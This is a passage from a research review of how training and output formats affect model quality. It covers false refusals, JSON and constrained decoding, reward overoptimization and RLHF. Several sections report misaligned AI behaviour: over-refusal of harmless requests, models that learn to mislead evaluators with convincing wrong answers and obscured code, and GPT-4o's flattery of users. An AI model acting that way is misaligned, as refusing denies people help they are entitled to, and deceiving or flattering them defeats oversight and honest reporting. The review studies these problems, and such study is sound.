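r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s is how well it follows the policy, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives. Suppose someone asks a risky question. A full answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training would favour it. For a harmless question, a full answer can earn the maximum.

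To isolate the effect of safe completions, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a model rate the helpfulness of the safe responses from 1 to 4. Safe completions raised the rating by more than one point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on harmless and ambiguous ones. People also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the other version 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other's.

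Most of this gain does not come from fewer false refusals. A malicious request should not get a full answer, but the response can still earn a higher score, because a bare refusal scores 1 point and a refusal with useful alternatives scores up to 3. The small gain on harmless prompts is the closest measure of the change in false refusals. On 620 biology prompts, some of which were harmless but sounded dangerous, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

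According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), researchers increasingly train models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. This makes false refusals harder to count, because a model can also fail a harmless request by answering only part of it. Jordan's judges labeled partial answers separately, so the refusal rates above exclude them.

### Lost ability, a misplaced boundary or a deliberate trade

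When a model refuses a harmless request, it usually still has the ability to answer. Kim and Kim produced false refusals without any training by putting example conversations in a base model's prompt. Llama answered 83% of the harmless requests when the example refusals gave only reasons, and 59% when they also included an apology. The weights were the same both times, so the model cannot have lost knowledge. In one example, a model declined to explain how to kill a Python process after seeing refusal statements, but explained it after seeing only reasons.

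The word experiments suggest that a model groups harmless requests with harmful ones because they look alike. Newer models seem to respond to more than the topic of a request. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to provide something usable, such as instructions or code, and asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. In 263 of those cases, the model gave the explanation every time.

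Even a well-placed refusal boundary involves a tradeoff. Consider a hypothetical system that scores each request's danger from 0 to 1 and refuses everything above a threshold.

| Threshold | Harms missed, per 1,000 harmful requests | Harmless requests refused, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 120 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 150 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 prevents 40 more harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests but causes 110 more false refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, so the change prevents 40 harmful answers and adds about 110,000 false refusals. That is roughly 2,750 false refusals for each harmful answer prevented, which may be reasonable for help with a biological weapon but not for tips on stealing a car.

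In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, and acknowledges that its classifiers will "continue to block some benign or borderline uses".

Better training can reduce refusals of harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through. A system that had learned fewer misleading cues might miss the same 50 harmful requests at a threshold of 0.5 but refuse only 10 harmless ones instead of 40. Differences between current models suggest there is room for this improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini both refused 97.4% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, but Gemini refused 19.3% of OR-Bench-Hard's harmless requests and GPT-5 mini refused 25.9%.

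A fall in false refusals does not by itself show that a system has become better at recognising harm. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block less, but that the classifier kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Outsiders would also need to know what share of dangerous requests the classifier missed before and after retraining to tell how much of the change came from greater accuracy and how much from greater permissiveness.

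## Answers in JSON: what a required format costs

A refusal withholds the answer. A required format only changes how the model has to write the answer, but that can be enough to make it wrong. The most common format is JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field:

`{"reasoning": "40 × $10 + 5 × $12 = $460", "answer": 460}`

Developers can get a model to answer in JSON without changing its weights, so any lost accuracy has to come from the wording of the prompt, the software that selects each token, a length limit, or the grading.

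### The first study and a reply

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues made the first systematic study of the problem. They gave five models three reasoning tests and four classification tests, with nine versions of each prompt. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a format described in the prompt, and in JSON mode, a setting commercial providers offer for producing valid JSON. Reasoning scores mostly fell as the format restrictions tightened, but classification scores often held steady or rose, perhaps because the format limited the models to the permitted labels.

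The table shows, for four of the models, the percentage of GSM8K's school mathematics problems each solved when the prompt asked for prose, JSON with no particular fields, or JSON with named fields.

| Model | Prose | JSON, any fields | JSON, named fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

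Some of these losses seem to come from answers that the parser couldn't read. Tam and colleagues report parsing errors in 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses on GSM8K and in 23% of Llama's, close to the 63 and 26 points that the two models lost. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors, so it must have given more wrong answers.

Another test, joining the last letters of four names, shows one way a required format can hurt performance. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to help.

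In *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), Kurt objected that the study had compared different prompts. Kurt works for .txt, which develops Outlines, a library for constrained decoding, and so has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is easy to check. On the last-letter test, the JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't mention JSON, the fields or any particular tool. Llama scored below 10% with that prompt, compared with about 70% when it answered in prose.

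Kurt wrote a new prompt that showed the required fields and one solved example. With this prompt, Llama scored 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it. The test has 150 questions, so the four-point lead is six answers and could be chance. The new prompt also removed a loss of about 60 points with the format still enforced, and that larger change is hard to dispute.

The grading method also affected the scores. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to find the answer in each response. Kurt regraded one set of their stored prose responses and found 35% correct using a strict text pattern, 57% using the second model, and 61% using a few looser patterns.

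A later test by Tam and colleagues also suggests that stricter formats do not always do more harm. GPT-4o-mini solved 94.6% of GSM8K problems when it answered in prose, 87.2% when the prompt described the format, and 91.7% when OpenAI's software enforced the exact fields.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding repeats the same steps for every token:

1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability.
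2. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the format.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

As a formula,

p_C(x_t | x_<t) = p(x_t | x_<t) × 1[x_t is allowed] / Z_t.

Here x_t is the next token and x_<t is everything before it. The bracket equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens. For example, at the start of a JSON response, a model might give an opening brace a probability of 0.5, a code fence 0.3 and the word "The" 0.2. Only the brace is allowed, so Z_t is 0.5 and the brace's probability becomes 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

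Many researchers blamed masking for the lost accuracy, because the software checks only whether the next token is allowed. Suppose a response can begin with token A, which has a probability of 0.9, or token B, which has 0.1. After A, the model would keep to the format 10% of the time, and after B, 90% of the time. If someone let the model write freely and discarded the invalid responses, half of the valid ones would begin with A, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. With masking, 90% of responses begin with A, and most of those continue with text to which the model gave a low probability. Several groups have developed decoding methods that correct this bias.

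### The request and the decoder

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), at the University of California, San Diego, measured how much of the loss comes from masking in *The Format Tax*. They had models answer the same questions in three ways: freely, with a prompt that asked for a format, and with that kind of prompt plus constrained decoding. The difference between the first two measures the effect of the request, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the decoder.

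Six models with downloadable weights answered questions from Math-500, GPQA and ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles). The required formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a place for reasoning and then one for the answer. A correct answer counted even if the model broke the format. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests and the change from that average in percentage points.

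| Model | Free response | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo3-7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |

On average, requesting a format lowered scores by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, test and format, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect was already present with the prompt alone.

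That count understates how much the decoder contributes to the loss, because a combination is counted among the 36 even if enforcement then doubles its loss. On Math-500, asking for JSON lowered the six models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. With enforcement, SmolLM3-3B's loss grew from 11.9 points to 22.8.

Requiring a format seems to do harm by changing how much the model writes. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free and formatted responses. The formatted response was shorter in 71% of them, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned wrong most often when the formatted response was much shorter or much longer than the free one. The models answered each question only once, with random sampling, so some answers would have changed even without a required format. Still, we would expect this pattern if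 a model skips part of its working to fit the format.

Recent closed models did much better. Asking for a format raised average accuracy by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points each for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, but lowered it by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5 nano. The largest gains came on the logic puzzles, where a field for reasoning may have led the models to work through the clues more carefully. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the recent models did better because the companies had trained them on structured output or for some other reason.

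GPT-5.4 nano is also the clearest case of harm from the decoder. Asking for XML lowered its Math-500 score by 2.7 points, while enforcing XML lowered it by 59.4. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Enforcing JSON did little or no harm. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for JSON and that the training did not carry over to other formats.

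### Long forms and short limits

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a required format hurts performance when the model has little spare capacity. In this study, requiring JSON lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 36 points, although the model had lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests.

Fan used a much more demanding format. Its instructions were 1,774 characters long and required the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list every known value, check each step and suggest another method, all inside JSON. Fan also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, compared with 8,192 in Lee and colleagues' study.

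As a control, Fan asked for nearly all the same information in prose. The table shows the average percentage of 100 hard competition problems each model solved over three runs.

| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

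On the easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed each model's score by four points or less.

Most of Haiku's drop in accuracy came from running out of tokens. It reached the limit in 49% of its JSON responses, and 45 of those 49 responses were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose to 81.7%, and at 8,192 it reached 84.0%. The short limit accounts for 31.5 of the 36.2 points Haiku lost.

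GPT-4o-mini never reached the token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 changed its score only from 34% to 36%. The longer instructions account for about 9 of the 28 points it lost, and having to write in JSON accounts for the other 19. Fan suggests that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields interferes with the mathematics. If so, this would be capacity competition within one response, over something other than tokens.

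The results for simpler forms fit that explanation. In the same set of runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0% in prose, 58.3% with one reasoning field and an answer field, 47.1% with a structured list of steps, and 36.3% with the full form. But the longer forms also had longer instructions and changed what the model wrote about, so the decline can't be attributed to JSON formatting alone.

#### Two Claude models with the same accuracy

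The results for Haiku and Sonnet are a problem for Fan's argument that models lose accuracy in JSON because the problems are near the limit of their ability. The two models solved nearly the same share of problems in prose, so they should have lost about the same amount of accuracy, but they didn't. Fan replies that Sonnet was further from its limit, because it wrote less. On the problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

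This explains why Haiku ran out of tokens and Sonnet usually did not, but it doesn't show that JSON interfered with Haiku's reasoning. With a generous token limit, Haiku lost only 4.7 points, or about five problems, so there is little difference between the two models left to explain.

Sonnet's result is also less certain than it looks. When Fan later repeated the test with the full form, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the earlier run of that experiment. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model, since Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable. That is possible, but it would be a strange coincidence if such a change affected only the most demanding format. If the later scores are right, the full form lowered Sonnet's score by about 30 points.

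Fan's wider comparison covers four models on four harder tests, so it doesn't rely on this pair. A model tended to lose more from JSON on one test if it did worse in prose on the others. Fan also found a small loss for Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME problems, though it could be due to chance.

#### Leaving no room to reason

The shortest form, which had only an answer field, sometimes did worse than a longer one. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with it and 58.7% when Fan added one reasoning field. An answer-only form forces the model to answer without written working.

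The same problem can arise in function calling, where a model fills in a program's inputs. GPT-4o-mini wrote no reasoning when Fan forced it to respond only with a function call, and it solved 10% of the hard problems, compared with 60% when it answered in prose. When the model was free to choose, it usually did not call the function and solved 57%.

### A proof that masking cannot hurt, and where it stops

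Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking alone can't lower a model's expected accuracy if the model's reasoning is the same with and without masking and the format allows the correct answer.

Suppose the model has finished reasoning and only the answer remains. The correct answer Y* is a sequence of T tokens, and its probability p(Y*) is the product of their probabilities. All of these tokens are allowed, so masking divides the probability of each one by Z_t. The new probability of the whole answer is

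p_C(Y*) = p(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T).

Every Z_t is above 0 and at most 1, so their product is too, and dividing p(Y*) by it can't make p(Y*) smaller. Expected accuracy is the probability of giving the correct answer, so it can't fall either. It rises if the model gave any probability to invalid tokens at any step on the way to the correct answer.

For example, a model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.60. At one step, tokens that would break the format have a total probability of 0.20, and at every other step only allowed tokens have any probability. The product of the Z values is then 0.80, so masking raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. If the remaining 0.20 was on wrong answers in a valid format, their probability also rises, to 0.25.

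The biased choice between tokens A and B is consistent with the proof. Suppose the only correct response begins with B and has a probability of 0.09. Masking raises this to 0.10, while discarding invalid responses would raise it to 0.50. Masking does not reduce the chance of any response it allows, though it may help much less than another method would.

#### The grader has to be equally strict

The proof counts an answer as correct only if it is in the required format. In the example above, the invalid 0.20 might have been the correct answer inside a code fence. If the grader had accepted code fences, masking would have lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.75.

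Nguyen and colleagues count JSON inside a code fence as a failure. That is reasonable if other software has to read the response directly, as with the GPT-4 programs that Python couldn't run. But some of the improvements they report are therefore improvements in whether software can read the response. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K, and only 0.2% of its responses were valid JSON. When the decoder also enforced the format, it scored 86.7%.

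They also constrained the answer itself. On the last-letter test, it had to be exactly four letters. When Llama 3 8B reasoned in prose and then gave its answer in JSON, enforcing JSON did not change its score of 53.6%, but adding the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%. In some of the printed examples, the rule only removed spaces between correct letters. In others, it restored a letter that the model had listed in its reasoning but left out of its answer.

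#### Reasoning inside the format

If the reasoning is part of the JSON, masking begins with the first token and can change the reasoning. The proof then no longer applies, because it requires the reasoning to be the same in both cases.

Suppose a model is asked for JSON. In half of its responses it reasons in prose before giving the JSON, and 90% of those are right. The other half begin with a brace, and 60% of those are right. A grader that accepts both kinds would mark 75% of the responses correct. Masking forces every response to begin with a brace, so accuracy falls to 60%. A grader that rejects any response containing prose would mark only 30% correct without masking. Under that grader, masking would appear to double the model's accuracy.

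Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint that excludes some good reasoning can either raise or lower accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to testing and running these models, reports that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B and about 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b. Merely asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing the format in the decoder can therefore cause most of the loss in some models, even though the request did more harm in Lee and colleagues' tests.

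Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that constrained decoding often helped base models but often hurt instruction-tuned models on text-generation tasks. One plausible reason is that instruction training teaches a model a habitual way of answering, which the format may rule out.

The prompt can also determine whether reasoning in JSON works at all. On the last-letter test, Llama 3 8B scored 2% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment and 77% in Kurt's. Both had the model reason inside JSON and used constrained decoding to limit the answer to four letters. Only Kurt's prompt included a solved example, which is probably the main reason for the difference.

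### No clear effect on GPT-4o

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues at American Express took particular care to match the prompts in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025). They converted one template into prose, JSON, XML and YAML, each with reasoning followed by an answer, and gave GPT-4o eight reasoning tasks. They compared its prose answer to each question with its answer in the required format, and report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 settings.

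The 48 settings are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. At the 5% level, format had a significant effect in two of the 24 combinations, one a loss and the other a gain. At the 10% level, it had a significant effect in three. If format made no difference, chance alone would produce an average of 1.2 such results at the 5% level and 2.4 at the 10% level, which is about what was found.

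However, the tests could have missed a real effect. GPT-4o scored 94% or more in prose on three of the tasks, which left little room to detect an improvement. On a set of questions about running computer systems, its score rose from 25% in prose to 33% in JSON, and even that increase was not statistically significant. The main experiments also requested the format without enforcing it, so they did not test masking.

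The results are consistent with Fan's. On hard mathematics, GPT-4o did about as well with a short JSON form as in prose, but scored 12 points lower with the full form. Yuan and colleagues used short forms, and most of their tasks did not require long derivations.

### Reason first, format second

If a required format interferes with reasoning, the model can reason freely first and put the result into the format afterwards. Tam and colleagues tried this with two calls to the model, and most of the models they tested scored nearly the same as they did in prose.

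Lee and colleagues found that a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of their 72 combinations and worsened it in two. For Qwen3-8B, a loss of about 8 points on Math-500 shrank to 1, and a loss of 11 on the logic puzzles became a gain of 1. On GPQA, the model scored 7 points higher than it did with free responses. The first call was the same free response, so the gain must have come from the second. The second call may have turned unclear answers into readable ones, in which case the free-response score was too low.

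Letting the model think at length before answering had a similar effect. Qwen3-32B's average losses on the three tests fell from 6–7 points to 1 point or less, compared with free responses that also followed long thinking. This may be why Yuan and colleagues found OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, less sensitive to format than GPT-4o. But thinking was riskier than a second call, and significantly worsened accuracy in 11 of the 72 combinations.

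Thinking barely helped with writing. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to write in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents, another model rated the text about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale, even with the LaTeX commands removed. A second call reduced the loss to 2.5 points, but with thinking it was still 9.

Fan told the model in a single prompt to solve the problem in prose and then convert the solution to JSON. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. But the JSON in this prompt had far fewer fields than the full form, so both the order and the size of the form changed. Haiku scored 82.0% when it formatted last and 86.0% when it reasoned inside a form of similar size, so the smaller form could explain its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7% when it formatted last and 47.1% when it reasoned inside the smaller form, so the order probably helped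 that model.

A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. In January, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that uses fewer tokens. The model reasons without constraints until it produces a trigger token, and the software then enforces the format. In the October study, Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens per response. Compared with putting everything in JSON, it raised Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K from 71.8% to 77.8%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 63.4% to 75.8%. Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored 91.9%, gained two points.

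### Where the lost points went

For small open models and simple forms, the prompt usually causes most of the loss. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it accounted for about 70% of the average loss and the decoder for the other 30%. On mathematics in JSON, the decoder's share was closer to 40%. But the decoder caused nearly all of the loss for GPT-5.4 nano in XML and for Llama-3.1-8B in JSON.

The prompt contributes to the loss in several ways. Fan's control shows that longer instructions can lower accuracy even when the answer is in prose. A required format can also shorten the reasoning or put it after the answer. A developer can fix these problems by removing unnecessary fields, putting the reasoning first and including a solved example.

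The token limit caused about 87% of Haiku's 36-point loss in Fan's study. It should matter much less when responses have plenty of room, but an evaluator can't assume this for a reasoning model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes an early accuracy of 27% for Qwen that turned out to result from a limit cutting off the model's thinking.

Scoring errors accounted for about a third of the apparent loss on Math-500. Lee and colleagues first found an average loss of 10.1 points using software that missed correct answers written differently from the key, such as "10%" instead of "10". The loss fell to 6.6 points when a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent. The software had misread formatted responses more often than free-form ones, which made the format look more harmful than it was. Nguyen and colleagues' strict rule on code fences had the opposite effect, making enforcement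 look more helpful than it would have with a lenient grader.

These drops in accuracy are not capability losses, because the weights never changed and the same model can usually recover most of the accuracy with a better prompt, more tokens or a later switch to JSON. People still get worse answers from a product that requires JSON from the first token. Training may affect how sensitive a model is to a required format, and the sensitivity seems avoidable, judging by the newer closed models. But these experiments compared finished models, so they did not test what made some of them more resistant.

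## Training on human approval: errors that please the judge

Unlike a required format, RLHF changes a model's weights to raise the reward model's score. That score can be wrong because the reward model incorrectly predicts what people would prefer, or because it correctly predicts that they would prefer a wrong answer. In both cases, training makes the overrated responses more common.

### How a search for high scores finds mistakes

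In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3 "What is full of holes but still holds water?", had it write many answers, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a score of 0.23, but out of 100 it was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, with a score of 0.90.

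More answers mean more chances to find one that the reward model overrates. Random error alone would produce some of this effect. Suppose a response's score is its true quality X plus an unrelated error Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with a score of s, the average true quality is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better. True quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error can't make responses worse.

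Responses can get worse when training moves them outside the range the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the human comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments, where models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. The reward model may also rely on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. For example, it may reward padding because informative answers tend to be long, even though padding adds no information.

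### The rise and fall of true reward

To measure the decline, Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model instead and called its score the gold reward. This model chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those choices. They then optimized responses against one of the smaller models and checked them with the gold reward.

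They measured how far the responses had moved from the starting model's by d, the square root of the KL divergence. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd).

When they used reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain over the starting model. α reflects how quickly optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors undo the gain. α and β both depend on the reward model.

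Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. For 1,000 answers, that is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen here for illustration, the first formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward would peak at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and fall back to its starting level at about 55.

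Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty, as in InstructGPT's training objective, only had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

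The decline in these experiments may not be a capability loss. Picking the best of n answers doesn't change the weights, so the model that produced the tornado answer could still write "A sponge", and a better reward model would have picked that answer. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but a lower gold reward doesn't show whether the model could still give the better answer if asked differently.

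The gold reward model also makes mistakes. Out of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the small reward model picked one that called a pothole "a structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored it above the correct answer, "A sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the errors of human raters.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a law for its effect. It treats the amount of data and how far training moves the model as separate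 budgets.

### Two reward models from one set of judgments

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same problem in 2022 using real human preferences. They split the preferences in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. If the responses had still been improving by the raters' standards, both scores should have kept rising.

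This is probably because each reward model had learned some accidental patterns from its own half of the data. A response that exploits one of these patterns scores high with one reward model but not the other. The test is practical because it requires only a second reward model, with no need for a gold standard.

However, the test can't detect a mistake that both halves share. If raters tended to prefer confident errors to hesitant correct answers, both reward models would learn that preference, and both scores would rise as the answers got worse. Researchers need tasks with known answers to detect this.

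### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the story but had only three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one.

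The researchers tried two reward models for the stories. One was trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare chatbots' responses. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests supplied with the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

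In all, 45 evaluators judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both times. Figures are percentages before and after RLHF, except the change in approval, which is in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
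|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved their answers more often. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

The story model made up evidence before RLHF too, but afterwards the evidence it made up was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The coding model's programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's pre-RLHF program for the same problem was also wrong, but it failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

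As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models by rewarding correct answers, or programs that passed all the tests. Accuracy rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less. The training algorithm was the same, so this is good evidence that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

#### The missing stories

The experiment may have made accuracy unusually hard to learn. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the study's code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 each. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the story.

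A reward model that isn't given the story can judge whether an argument sounds right but not whether it matches the text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original experiment with the general reward model, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the full text.

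Wen argued that the missing stories were acceptable because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help working out which arguments were true. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the specialised reward model on full stories.

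Wen and colleagues still found that people approved more wrong answers from these models. This finding is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the model the text it needs. The story task also can't show whether RLHF caused a capability loss, because the original model had almost no accuracy to lose. It started at about 52%, and guessing between the two options scores 50%.

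### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, support their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. It changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version the next day.

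OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how changing the balance between rewards can reverse a model's preference:

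| Response to a user's mistaken plan | Main reward | User approval | Total at 80% main, 20% approval | Total at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the mistake | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Neither reward has changed its judgment of either response. Praise wins as soon as the main reward's weight falls below 62.5%.

OpenAI's tests before release included mathematics, programming and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. A trial with a small group of users was also positive. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the model. The company later called this the wrong decision.

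The user trial could not have been a fully independent check, because OpenAI's trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. The split reward-model test has the same weakness, because a second measure doesn't help if it has the same bias as the first.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account gives no results from training the model without the new reward. The ratings are a plausible cause, but the account doesn't show how much each change contributed. The account also doesn't show a capability loss, only a change in what the model said to users. OpenAI removed the behaviour by restoring earlier weights, which would have worked whether or not the update had also damaged the model's abilities.

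### More errors without a reward

Flattery and factual errors can also appear when training uses no reward. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to sound warmer using only SFT. They collected 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations, rewrote each chatbot response in a warmer style while trying to keep its content the same, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten responses.

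The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between models and tests. The increase was largest on the medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on trivia (4.9 points).

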